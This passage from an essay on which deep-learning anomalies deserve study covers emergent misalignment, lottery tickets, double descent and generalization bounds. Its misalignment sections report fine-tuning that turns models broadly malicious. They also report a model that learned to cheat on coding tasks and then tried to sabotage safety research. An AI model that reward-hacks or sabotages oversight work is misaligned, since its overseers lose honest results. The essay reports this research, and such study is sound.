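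Simulator theory also left other outcomes open. Its defenders list several characters who might write such code but behave well elsewhere, including a spy protecting a cover story and an assistant to a security lecturer. They concede that nobody used the theory to find the effect, although the experiment was possible at least a year earlier. Betley's team knew the essay but had not been thinking about it. The theory fits the result but did not clearly imply it, so a researcher who held it before February 2025 could have expected either outcome.

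Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, which should be strongest on inputs that resemble the training data. They took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each prompt was from the average prompt in the harmful dataset. Another model scored the answers for evil. After fine-tuning, answers to prompts further from the training data received lower scores, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and score across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

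That does predict where misalignment will appear, though the headline figure probably overstates how well. Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the correlation from the best layer of each network, although the pattern held across many layers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted scores for individual questions from activity before fine-tuning and accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation. Neither result explains why the model turned malicious or why a request from a student prevents it. Both also came after the discovery, when researchers knew what to look for.

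A third way to reject the label is to compare the result with the working assumption that narrow training has narrow effects. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, remarks that a narrow change from a narrow lesson would have needed no explanation, which suggests that researchers would naturally have expected one. By that comparison, the result is a refuting anomaly. But the assumption already had known exceptions. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which further training on harmless examples also weakened a model's safety behaviour. Researchers who knew of that work could hardly have believed that narrow training never has side effects.

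The survey cannot settle the matter, because people may call a result surprising when they expected the opposite or when they had no expectation. The original classification seems right for explicit theories but doubtful for working assumptions.

A safety researcher can have good reason to investigate a surprising result without waiting to learn whether it contradicts a theory. Evans describes a follow-up in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained one of them on coding tasks in a setup close to its normal practice. Some of the tasks allowed cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it became misaligned in unrelated ways, and when Anthropic used it on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Anthropic also found some unintended misalignment in models that it had trained, for internal testing, to answer every request, including harmful ones.

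### From an oddity to a mechanism

Emergent misalignment was at first hard to study outside OpenAI's models. In the best openly available model, only 6% of answers were misaligned and a third were incoherent. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the insecure code in the training data with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. They reached misalignment rates of up to 40% with 99% of answers coherent. They found the effect in all nine models they tried, the smallest with half a billion parameters, so researchers could now study it with little compute.

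OpenAI analyzed GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. One feature corresponded to a toxic persona, and turning it up or down controlled the misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this approach to four open models. They fine-tuned each model on harmful and harmless versions of the same kind of material. They then picked about 30 features per model that differed in activity between the two versions and seemed relevant, such as those for sarcasm or manipulation.

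About a fifth of the features the team tried caused misalignment when added one at a time to a well-behaved model. The most powerful feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Other adjustments cut misalignment in fine-tuned models to about 1%. In three of the models, the team compared the selected features with random ones from the same pool. Misalignment averaged 0.2% or less with the random features and between 2 and 5% with the selected ones. The typical selected feature therefore had little effect, but the best were far stronger than chance would explain.

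Nadaf tested whether the persona exists before the harmful training begins. The alternative is that broad misalignment is a by-product of fine-tuning, which changes parts of the network that happen to affect many tasks. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model that had received no harmful training process identical responses under two instructions, one presenting the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the responses were the same, differences in the model's internal activity came from the instructions. For each of four subjects, Nadaf summarised these differences as a subspace defined by four directions in a 5,120-dimensional space. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give 4/5,120, or about 0.0008.

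Nadaf then removed the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning. If h is the activity at some layer and the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the operation replaces h with

h − VVᵀh,

which deletes the part of the activity that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest alone. Ordinary fine-tuning led to misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. With the subspace removed, the rate was 0.0% across 83 groups of questions, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the untouched model had the opposite effect. As the dose increased, the misalignment rate rose from 0.0% through 0.3, 5.6 and 19.8% to 45.4%, and a random direction of the same strength did nothing.

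This is good evidence that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model, but it has serious limits. All the measurements are from one model. Removing the subspace also wiped out the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it may have blocked bad characters of every kind. The phenomenon is defined by insecure code causing more misalignment than the classroom version, and this model's answers did not show that difference. Insecure code led to misalignment in 1.8 to 5.2% of them, and the classroom version in 4.5 to 8.0%. Nadaf did find a small difference in the expected direction in the first step of training, where insecure code pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers.

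Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. When they instructed a model to play an evil character, its answers were about as evil on prompts far from the harmful dataset as on prompts close to it, unlike those of a fine-tuned model. They also found the direction associated with misalignment in models trained on different datasets. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice were very similar, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical, but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made that model worse.

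Part of this conflict comes from the choice of data. Nadaf's evidence that separately trained models change in the same direction comes from three advice datasets, and Li and colleagues agree that such datasets produce similar directions. The format of the examples also seems to matter more than the persona account implies. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Vetter and colleagues found that web stories about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, but question-and-answer pairs based on them did. Zhang and colleagues got some broad misalignment even from the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions, and more from the most downvoted. A complete explanation will probably have to combine persona, format and some loss of earlier safety training.

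Nearly two years after the discovery, researchers can produce the effect at will and suppress it, but they still disagree about why it happens. Damian and colleagues explained the edge of stability faster, which fits the idea that a failed derivation helps researchers find an explanation. The difference may also arise because large language models are much harder to analyse than small image classifiers.

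### Sorting oddities without a theory

When no theory made a prediction, controls can help distinguish an important surprise from a quirk of one dataset. Researchers need some way to choose, because fine-tuned models behave strangely too often for every case to be pursued. The secure-code comparison showed that training on code was not enough to cause misalignment, and the classroom comparison suggested that intent mattered. Similarly, Brown ruled out life as the cause of the jittering by observing it in particles of window glass.

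Controls can also show that part of a real effect is an artefact. In one set of experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces most of this rapid recovery to a difference in response length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Broad misalignment still occurred, but it was more sensitive to superficial features of the data than earlier work had implied.

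Replicating an anomaly in other models tests whether it is general, but only if researchers replicate the same anomaly. One commenter on the forum post by Turner and colleagues argued that they had made the effect stronger by making it less surprising, since bad medical advice is closer to bad life advice than insecure code is. Insecure code had barely produced the effect in comparable open models. Turner and colleagues replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting that someone murder her husband was broad enough. The later results on format suggest that the commenter had a point. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models on thirteen datasets and finds large differences in susceptibility, with no clear relation to size. Models with similar overall rates of misbehavior can also misbehave in different ways, so similar rates are weak evidence that two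 laboratories have seen the same anomaly.

Surveys like the one Betley's team ran are cheap, and mixing real results with invented ones makes it harder for people to claim they expected the outcome all along. A laboratory could use the same method to compare how surprising several unexplained results are before choosing one to pursue. But surprise is a poor measure of importance. Few people would want to spend a year studying why fine-tuning on medical records made a model persistently use sailing metaphors, even if the effect survived every control, appeared in nine models and surprised everyone in the survey.

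## The case for choosing anomalies by reach or usefulness instead

Some researchers would judge any anomaly mainly by whether explaining it would change how people build or think about neural networks, regardless of whether it contradicts a theory. An explanation of the sailing metaphors, for example, would probably not change either. One proposal ranks anomalies by how useful an explanation would be, and another by how many kinds of network show the behaviour.

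### Edge cases and prime numbers

The case for usefulness comes from Jeffares and van der Schaar, who focus mainly on what they call edge cases, phenomena that challenge researchers' intuitions but rarely appear in practical applications. Their examples are double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis, which concerns small networks hidden inside large ones. They found these three names in more than a hundred papers at each of the 2024 conferences. By June 2025, the papers that introduced the three had 7,272 citations in total.

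Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that all this work is equally valuable. When a phenomenon causes trouble in real systems, even a narrow explanation may help engineers fix it. When it causes none, explaining it for its own sake may be no more useful than solving a puzzle, and the reason to study it is to try to improve a theory of something more general. By this standard, emergent misalignment deserves attention however it relates to theory, because it has appeared in training similar to a company's normal practice.

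They contrast narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which fit a single phenomenon, with broad explanatory theories, which cover a general aspect of deep learning, such as how performance changes with size, and which researchers can revise or refute. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two, because anyone with a network's parameters and an input can calculate every activation, output and gradient exactly without learning a general principle.

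To show that a theory can fit results without explaining them, they invented one for double descent and grokking together. They rounded the parameters of their networks to whole numbers and counted the primes. Averaged over ten runs, the count tracked test performance closely in both cases. The match arises because neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a network with small weights contains few primes. In the grokking experiment, most weights start close to zero and grow later in training, as test accuracy rises. In the double descent experiment, the larger networks also have more parameters to count.

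The prime-number theory is easy to refute. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying everything that feeds into a ReLU neuron by ten and dividing everything that leaves it by ten usually changes the number of primes but never changes the network's answers. The example is deliberately absurd, but it shows that explaining two anomalies at once doesn't guarantee that a theory is broad.

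Jeffares and van der Schaar base their position on a form of pragmatism in which a conceptual advance is valuable only insofar as it is useful, in a broad sense. They argue that most of the field already thinks this way, and cite a survey of the values expressed in machine-learning papers. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, and real-world application in more than half. The survey is reasonable evidence of what researchers want, or at least of what they think reviewers want, but it doesn't show that choosing projects by expected usefulness produces more useful results.

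### What became of the lottery tickets

The lottery ticket hypothesis is the best of their examples for testing that, because its discoverers said early on how they hoped it would be useful. Engineers have pruned neural networks since the 1980s and can often delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without harming its accuracy. Training the smaller network from the start would save computation too, but in researchers' experience, pruned networks learned poorly when trained from scratch.

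Frankle and Carbin (2018) reported an exception in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network from random initial weights and deleted the weights that ended up closest to zero. They then reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained the smaller network. In their main experiments they repeated this cycle, typically deleting 20% of the remaining weights each time, which leaves about 21% of the original weights after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen.

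Let θ₀ be the initial weights and m a mask, a list with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to delete. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that for some mask with very few 1s, a subnetwork trained from m ⊙ θ₀ (each weight multiplied by its entry in the mask) will match or beat the full network's test accuracy without needing more training steps. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

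In a small network trained on images of handwritten digits, a ticket (a pruned network reset to its original initial weights) with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss, the usual signal to stop training, 38% sooner than the full network. A ticket with 3.6% of the weights did about as well as the full network. These results depended on the initial values. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random initial weights, accuracy fell below the full network's once 21% of the weights were left, compared with 2.9% when they kept the original values.

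The old belief was too general, because very sparse networks are hard to train from most random starting points, but not all. The result is therefore a refuting anomaly for a working assumption, and it also had an obvious possible use. Frankle and Carbin hoped someone could design a training method that finds the winning tickets and prunes as early as possible.

The lottery ticket finding did not lead to a practical method. The original procedure identifies a ticket only after training the full network, sometimes fifteen times or more, so it doesn't save training computation. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tested four of the methods other researchers had proposed for pruning before training. All four generally outperformed random pruning, but none matched ordinary pruning after training.

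A control experiment suggested why. When the team shuffled which weights to delete within each layer, keeping the number the same, accuracy stayed the same or improved. The methods had determined roughly how much to prune in each layer, but their choice of individual weights didn't help. Shuffling does reduce accuracy when the pruning comes after training. Even a good method might not have saved much money, since it is unclear how far modern hardware can take advantage of deleting weights scattered across a network.

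The hypothesis itself also ran into trouble in larger networks. At the standard learning rate, tickets in several common image networks fell 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points short of the full network's accuracy when training restarted from the initial weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for what separated the successes from the failures. They made two copies of a network and trained them on the same examples in different random orders, which gave two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂. Then they measured the error E at points along the straight line between the two:

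barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)],

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected, meaning that one can slide from one to the other without passing through worse networks. The team then called the original network stable, because the random order of the examples no longer affected which low-error region it ended up in.

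The small digit network was stable from the start. ResNet-20, a larger image network, became stable after about 3% of training, and the much larger ResNet-50 after about 20%. Pruned subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they were stable. This suggested resetting the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. When the researchers did this, tickets appeared in the large networks too.

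Linear mode connectivity has outlasted interest in lottery tickets. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits the team with coining the term and first recognising the idea's importance. The idea is relevant to attempts to combine models by averaging their weights, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) still builds on it. Before the team's work, other researchers had joined trained networks by curved paths of low error.

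Jeffares and van der Schaar also see the influence of lottery tickets in methods that store weights with fewer digits or fine-tune only a few of them. That influence is harder to verify, because engineers knew from pruning that most weights are dispensable. In *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) still listed efficiency and scalability as open problems and complained that researchers had no agreed experimental set-up. In 2023, Frankle told an interviewer that he didn't think people should be working on lottery tickets as a research area, though he thought the original paper had lessons for how to do science.

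In 2018, a researcher choosing anomalies by contradiction and one choosing by usefulness could both have picked the anomaly behind the lottery ticket hypothesis. It never led to the practical use that made it attractive. Its most lasting result came from asking why the hypothesis failed in larger networks, so that work also began with a contradiction, this time of the hypothesis. As a single case, this is only weak evidence against choosing anomalies by expected use.

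### Behaviour that many networks share

Simon and colleagues put more weight on reach. They argue that behaviours which recur across architectures, datasets and tasks "clarify which phenomena call for explanation". For example, convolutional networks and transformers have very different designs, but they perform about equally well on images when trained with the same computation, data and recipe. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Networks trained on different tasks, or even one on text and another on images, develop similar internal representations, and the similarity grows as the models get larger and better.

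They reason that behaviour common to many systems should depend mainly on what those systems share, so its explanation is likely to be simpler than a full account of any one of them. They compare this to physics, where very different materials can behave alike at large scales because most of their details stop mattering.

Neural scaling laws may be the best argument for choosing by reach. Within a family of architectures, the test loss of a large network follows a simple power law, where one might have expected it to depend on the network's design in a complicated way. This is closer to a surprise in the absence of a theory than to a contradiction of one, yet engineers use the laws to decide how to allocate computation. A laboratory that strictly preferred contradictions would have given the laws low priority, even though they are among the most useful regularities in the field.

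Reach also affects how much a contradiction should count. Simon and colleagues want a theory that is explicit about its limits, and they expect it to fail in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. They accept this in exchange for a simple account of the networks people care about. A contradiction that appeared only in such a case would therefore matter little. This seems reasonable, since physicists still use the ideal gas law even though it fails for a box of three molecules.

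Defenders of a theory can dismiss any awkward result as handcrafted, much as they can declare an awkward fact to be outside the theory's domain. The remedy is to state the limits in advance, and Simon and colleagues do something like this for an idea they call the Discretization Hypothesis. Many theorists believe that real networks are best understood as approximations to infinitely large ones. If so, being finite should save computation and other resources but typically worsen performance. The hypothesis would be falsified if researchers found that finite size gives a general benefit they cannot get in any other way. A benefit in one peculiar network would not be enough.

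Reach is also hard to measure. Researchers can compare the representations of two networks in many ways, and Simon and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which the apparent convergence depended crucially on the method used. Some of an anomaly's apparent reach may therefore come from the choice of measure. Simon and colleagues add that nobody knows the full range of settings in which the convergence holds.

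### Where usefulness and reach disagree

The two proposals give different advice about the image generators that produce matching pictures. Simon and colleagues want to explain this behaviour because it spans architectures. It causes no obvious engineering problem, and Jeffares and van der Schaar would first ask what explaining it might help people do. Simon and colleagues advise young researchers to value scientific understanding over state-of-the-art performance, and warn that tacking an engineering benefit onto a scientific paper usually dilutes the science.

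Grokking has little reach, because it occurs mostly in small networks trained on artificial tasks such as arithmetic, but studying it has been useful. It led Prieto and colleagues to notice numerical errors in Softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, and to develop a more stable version. Jeffares and van der Schaar count that as the kind of broader value research on anomalies should aim for.

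The two positions are closer when considered over the long run. Simon and colleagues list usefulness as a requirement for their theory, and they hope it will greatly reduce the trial and error of choosing training settings. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that the benefits of research may take a very long time to appear. The two groups disagree mainly about whether a researcher should consider those benefits when choosing a project.

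Both proposals still depend on contradiction. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend using edge cases to stress-test current beliefs and find counterexamples, and only a belief that rules something out can have a counterexample. Their checklist has researchers consider, when choosing a problem, which theories or assumptions the phenomenon challenges. Their exemplary case is double descent, because engineers who trust the textbook account would stop enlarging a model as soon as its performance began to fall. Simon and colleagues also insist on quantitative predictions that experiments can falsify.

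The two approaches therefore differ largely in which question comes first. Someone who favours contradiction asks whether an anomaly conflicts with a theory, and then how much depends on that theory, whereas Jeffares and van der Schaar start with what depends on the answer. Their approach also gives more weight to anomalies that don't refute a theory, since researchers can improve a theory by filling a gap in it, as Laplace did with Newton's.

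### Forecasts and toy models

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that a noisy estimate of an anomaly's usefulness is still better than a random one, in reply to the objection that nobody can foresee usefulness. They point out that funding bodies try to direct money to research with practical impact, and that researchers constantly choose between questions anyway.

The statistical part of this reply is sound. Suppose a researcher ranks ten anomalies by expected usefulness, and the guesses have a correlation of only 0.2 with actual usefulness. If both are normally distributed, the highest of the ten guesses is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The top-ranked anomaly's actual usefulness is then on average 0.2 × 1.54, or about 0.31, standard deviations above the mean, which is a modest gain for almost no effort.

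But nobody has shown that the correlation is as high as 0.2. Funders try to predict impact, but that doesn't show that they succeed. The normal distribution is also a generous assumption, because a few projects may account for most of the value, and those may be the hardest to predict. Jeffares and van der Schaar observe that much of the practical value of research on their three phenomena emerged as a by-product, which is the kind of value a forecast of usefulness is most likely to miss. Frankle and Carbin knew their subject best, and their hope for training that takes less compute was a sensible forecast, but it failed.

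Another objection to both proposals is that they could lead researchers to ignore small, artificial settings, which can expose faults that are hard to see in large systems. For example, the conflict between the edge of stability and theory would have been much harder to notice without full-batch training. Simon and colleagues now list the edge of stability among the field's simple empirical laws.

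They also value toy models more than their remark about handcrafted cases might suggest. They recommend studying simplified networks whose behaviour researchers can calculate exactly, and they mention the view that any complete theory must cover these as well. On that view, a theory's failure in a simplified network would matter. They need a way to tell a simplified but representative network from a merely peculiar one, and no general test for that exists. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that toy models also require little computing power or specialist knowledge and are often simple enough for mathematical analysis.

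Small settings can also mislead, as lottery tickets did. The original hypothesis depended on the network being stable from the start of training, and the digit network was the only one Frankle and colleagues found to be so. Researchers can find out whether a small-scale result holds more generally by measuring the same quantity in larger systems, such as sharpness for the edge of stability or the error barrier for lottery tickets. A researcher who had dismissed the tickets as a small-scale curiosity would have missed their counterpart in ResNet-50, which appeared once training restarted from a slightly later point.

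## Did double descent and grokking contradict a theory of generalization?

Researchers often present double descent and grokking as results that contradicted the theory of generalization. If so, both are good examples of anomalies worth pursuing for that reason. Others reply that the theory always allowed both results, and that they contradicted only a habit of thought. The dispute goes back to a 2016 experiment, before either phenomenon had its present name.

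### Networks that memorize random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, then trained ordinary image networks without changing the networks' settings. The photographs no longer held any information about their labels, so one would expect training to fail, or at least become much slower.

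A version of the Inception network with 1.65 million parameters fitted 100% of a training set with scrambled labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the real labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. When trained on the real labels, the same network also fitted 100% of the training set, but its test accuracy was between 85.75% and 89.31%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of 1.2 million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

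These numbers are awkward for explanations of generalization that depend on capacity, meaning how many different patterns a type of network could represent. One capacity measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Another, Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class can match random labels of +1 and −1. For a class H and n training inputs, it is

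R̂ₙ(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ],

where each σᵢ is a random sign and E is the average over those signs. If the functions output values between −1 and +1 and can match any set of signs, the result is 1, the highest possible value. A bound that contains it then permits any gap between training and test error.

The argument extends to every measure that ignores the labels. Zhang and colleagues kept the network, the training method and the photographs the same and changed only the labels. The gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 percentage points with random labels and 11 to 14 with real ones. A valid bound calculated from the architecture alone must be at least as large as the larger gap, so it cannot explain the smaller one. Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the outcome of training, fails for the same reason.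 *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the article, turned this into a test. A measure that takes the same value on real and random labels is not a good measure of generalization.

The other conventional explanation was regularization, meaning weight decay and other methods of reducing overfitting. Regularization helped, but most of the networks' success did not depend on it. When Zhang and colleagues turned off weight decay and random cropping, Inception still reached 85.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, removing all regularization lowered accuracy by about 18 points to 59.80%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

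None of this contradicted a theorem. A guarantee that the generalization gap will not exceed 100 points held for every network in the study. But the belief that capacity bounds explained why networks generalize did fail. Theorists had still been able to hope that a sharper calculation of capacity would give a useful number for these networks, but the experiment showed that no calculation that left out the labels could do so. The small gap on real data was still a non-refuting anomaly for the bounds, but researchers now had evidence that the bounds failed to explain it because they left out the labels.

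### Past the end of the textbook curve

Double descent contradicted a more specific belief, which comes from a piece of algebra. For squared error, the expected test error of any learning method splits into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far the method's average prediction, over many possible training sets, lies from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions change from one training set to another. The bias-variance equation always holds. Statisticians usually add that a larger model has lower bias and higher variance, so that test error follows a U-shaped curve with the best model size in the middle, but this does not follow from the equation. A well-known textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman nevertheless warns that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

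Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve to much larger models in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. In one experiment, they fitted a linear model to random features of 10,000 images of handwritten digits. As they added features, test error first fell and then rose, following the familiar U. At 10,000 features, the model had just enough features to fit every training example, but it could not classify new digits. Past that point, called the interpolation threshold, test error fell again and ended up lower than at the bottom of the U.

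They found a similar curve in neural networks with one hidden layer. The threshold came when the number of parameters equalled the number of examples times the number of classes. For 4,000 digits in ten classes, that is 40,000 parameters, which takes only about 50 hidden neurons.

Their explanation is that a larger model contains more functions that fit the training data exactly, and some of these are smoother than any that a smaller model contains. If training tends to find the smooth ones, extra parameters help. They illustrated this by fitting a curve through ten points. The fitted coefficients had a combined size of about 695 with 40 random features and about 159, on the same scale, with 4,000. The curve fitted with 4,000 features also looked smoother.

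Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, showed that the pattern also occurs in modern image networks and in transformers for translation. They proposed that test error peaks when the number of training examples is close to the effective model complexity, which is the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Since longer training lets a network fit more examples, they expected a second descent during a single training run too, and they found one. Adding data moves the peak towards larger models, so for some sizes of transformer, 4.5 times as much training data made performance worse.

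Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis is still informal. They had no principled way to decide how much error counts as almost none, and could not say how wide the harmful region around the peak would be. The peak was strongest when some training labels were wrong. With clean labels, one type of network showed a peak on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but only a plateau on CIFAR-10. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, the phenomenon appears in networks trained without early stopping or regularization. Engineers commonly use both, so few would have seen it by accident.

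By 2018, engineers already believed that larger networks were better, and common advice was to choose one big enough to fit the training data effortlessly. The peak in error surprised them, but the second descent did not. Statisticians expected error to rise and were surprised that it fell again. Double descent therefore contradicted a working assumption in each community, and those assumptions already contradicted each other.

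### Wilson's defence of the older theory

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, denies that any of this called for new theory. He accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not explain it. But theorists have long had other generalization bounds, in which the penalty depends on the function a network learned rather than on all the functions it could have learned. The simplest is the countable hypothesis bound, whose roots Wilson traces to 1984.

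To use it, a researcher first gives every possible trained network h a prior probability P(h), without looking at the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error R(h) on new data then satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where R̂(h) is the training error, Δ is the range of possible errors and n is the number of training examples. The second term is the penalty for complexity. Suppose the prior favours networks with short descriptions, and that C bits are enough to store h. Then

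ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

The penalty now depends on how small a file the trained network fits into, however many parameters it has.

CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training examples. If the network compresses to 5,000 bits, C ln 2 is about 3,466 and 2 ln C is about 17. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3. With error measured from 0 to 1, the penalty is √(3,486/100,000), or about 0.19. If the network also fits its training data perfectly, its error on new data is at most about 19%.

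Storing a million parameters at 32 bits each gives a penalty of about 15, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 1. The bound is also useless for a network that has memorized random labels. Each random label from ten classes carries about 3.32 bits, so 50,000 labels carry about 166,000 bits. No method can compress the network below that size, because anyone with the network and the photographs could recover the labels. Even at that size, the penalty is about 1.07. A valid bound could not be much lower, because the true error is about 0.9.

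The bound can therefore distinguish a network that learned from one that memorized, which is the test that Zhang and colleagues set. It can also be fairly tight in practice. Wilson cites a related calculation that guaranteed, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

Wilson argues that the underlying idea is familiar too. His example is a polynomial of very high degree, trained with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x it multiplies. If the data lie on a straight line, the model learns a straight line, because using higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, it can use the higher powers to pass through every point. Benign overfitting means that a model can fit noise perfectly and still generalizes well on structured data. Wilson reproduced it with this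 polynomial. He also used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is not a neural network, to reproduce the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels. He traces double descent to work that Opper and colleagues published in 1989.

### Permission and prediction

An upper limit on error can permit a result without predicting it. The weak point in Wilson's defence is C, the network's compressed size, which a researcher measures after training. In 2015, nobody could have used the bound to predict whether a network with a million parameters would compress to 5,000 bits or hardly at all. A network that hardly compressed might have generalized badly, and the bound would still have held.

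Predicting double descent would also require explaining why error peaks, which no upper limit on error can do, and why networks past the threshold become more compressible as they grow. Wilson reports evidence that they do, but calls the reason an open question. His best clue is that flat solutions, whose weights can change somewhat without raising the loss, take up a growing share of the possible solutions as the number of parameters increases.

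Many theorists believe that large networks generalize because of something like an implicit bias, a built-in preference of the training method for certain solutions. Zhang and colleagues pointed out an example in linear models, where stochastic gradient descent finds a solution with small weights even without a penalty on large ones. Every update adds some multiple of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero can only reach combinations of those inputs. When parameters outnumber examples, the one combination that fits the data exactly is also the solution with the smallest weights. Wilson disagrees with the common view, citing researchers who found networks that generalize competitively by drawing weights at random until the training loss was low. If so, good solutions are common enough that training can find them without an implicit bias, though he grants that such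 a bias can help.

The timing also makes it harder to claim that the older theory predicted these results. By Wilson's account, the general frameworks are decades old, but the first useful bound he cites for neural networks dates from 2017, after the random-label experiment. He says that bounds for large networks trained in the ordinary way became well known only around 2022. Simulator theory had the same problem with emergent misalignment, which it could accommodate once someone had found it.

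Wilson could fairly reply that he never claimed to offer a prediction. His thesis is that the phenomena are consistent with long-standing frameworks, and the calculation with 5,000 bits supports it. Double descent was therefore a non-refuting anomaly for those frameworks, which did not predict the shape of the curve. This does not show that the textbook belief survived. Wilson himself complains that the textbooks neglected what theorists already knew, so the better theory was one that few researchers used, not the prevailing one.

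### What the number of parameters measures

One can also defend the U-shaped curve by arguing that researchers plotted error against the wrong quantity. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) made this argument in *A U-turn on Double Descent* about the cases of double descent that Belkin and colleagues had found outside neural networks.

One case concerned decision trees, which sort examples into groups called leaves and predict the average label in each. Belkin and colleagues first let a single tree grow until it could have no more leaves. To add further parameters, they averaged more and more full-sized trees. The second descent began exactly where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. When Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately, they found no double descent. The error curve was shaped like a U or an L as the trees gained leaves,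 and error fell and then levelled off as the number of trees increased. They could move the peak or remove it by switching earlier.

A similar switch occurs in linear regression when the number of features passes n, the number of training examples. Beyond that point, infinitely many solutions fit the data, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest coefficients. Curth and colleagues proved that this solution makes the same predictions as a model with only n coefficients, fitted to n combinations of the features that can be constructed without the labels. Extra features improve the combinations but don't increase the number of fitted coefficients. The team alternated between the two ways of adding parameters and produced curves with several peaks, some of them far from the interpolation threshold.

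They then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective one. All the methods they studied predict a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ sᵢ(x)yᵢ. The effective number of parameters for a set of m inputs is

p = (n/m) Σⱼ Σᵢ sᵢ(xⱼ)²,

where j runs over the m inputs and i over the n training labels. If a method averages the labels of the k nearest examples, each weight is 1/k and p equals n/k. With 10,000 training examples, averaging five neighbours gives 2,000 effective parameters, while copying the single nearest label gives 10,000. When the team calculated p on test inputs and plotted error against it, the second descent folded back into a U.

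Curth and colleagues used their account to work out how to move the peak, and they succeeded in moving it. Their new horizontal axis is therefore more than an ad hoc hypothesis, even though a defender of a theory can always look for an axis that gives a curve the right shape. But the effective count depends on the trained model, so an engineer can't use it to choose a model size before training. The original study also covered only trees, boosting (which adds many small trees one after another) and linear regression.

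Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extended the measure to neural networks by approximating training as a sum of small linear updates. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs. As the networks grew past the threshold, the effective count kept rising on training images but fell on test images. This is direct evidence that larger networks can learn simpler functions, though the experiments covered only small networks and squared error.

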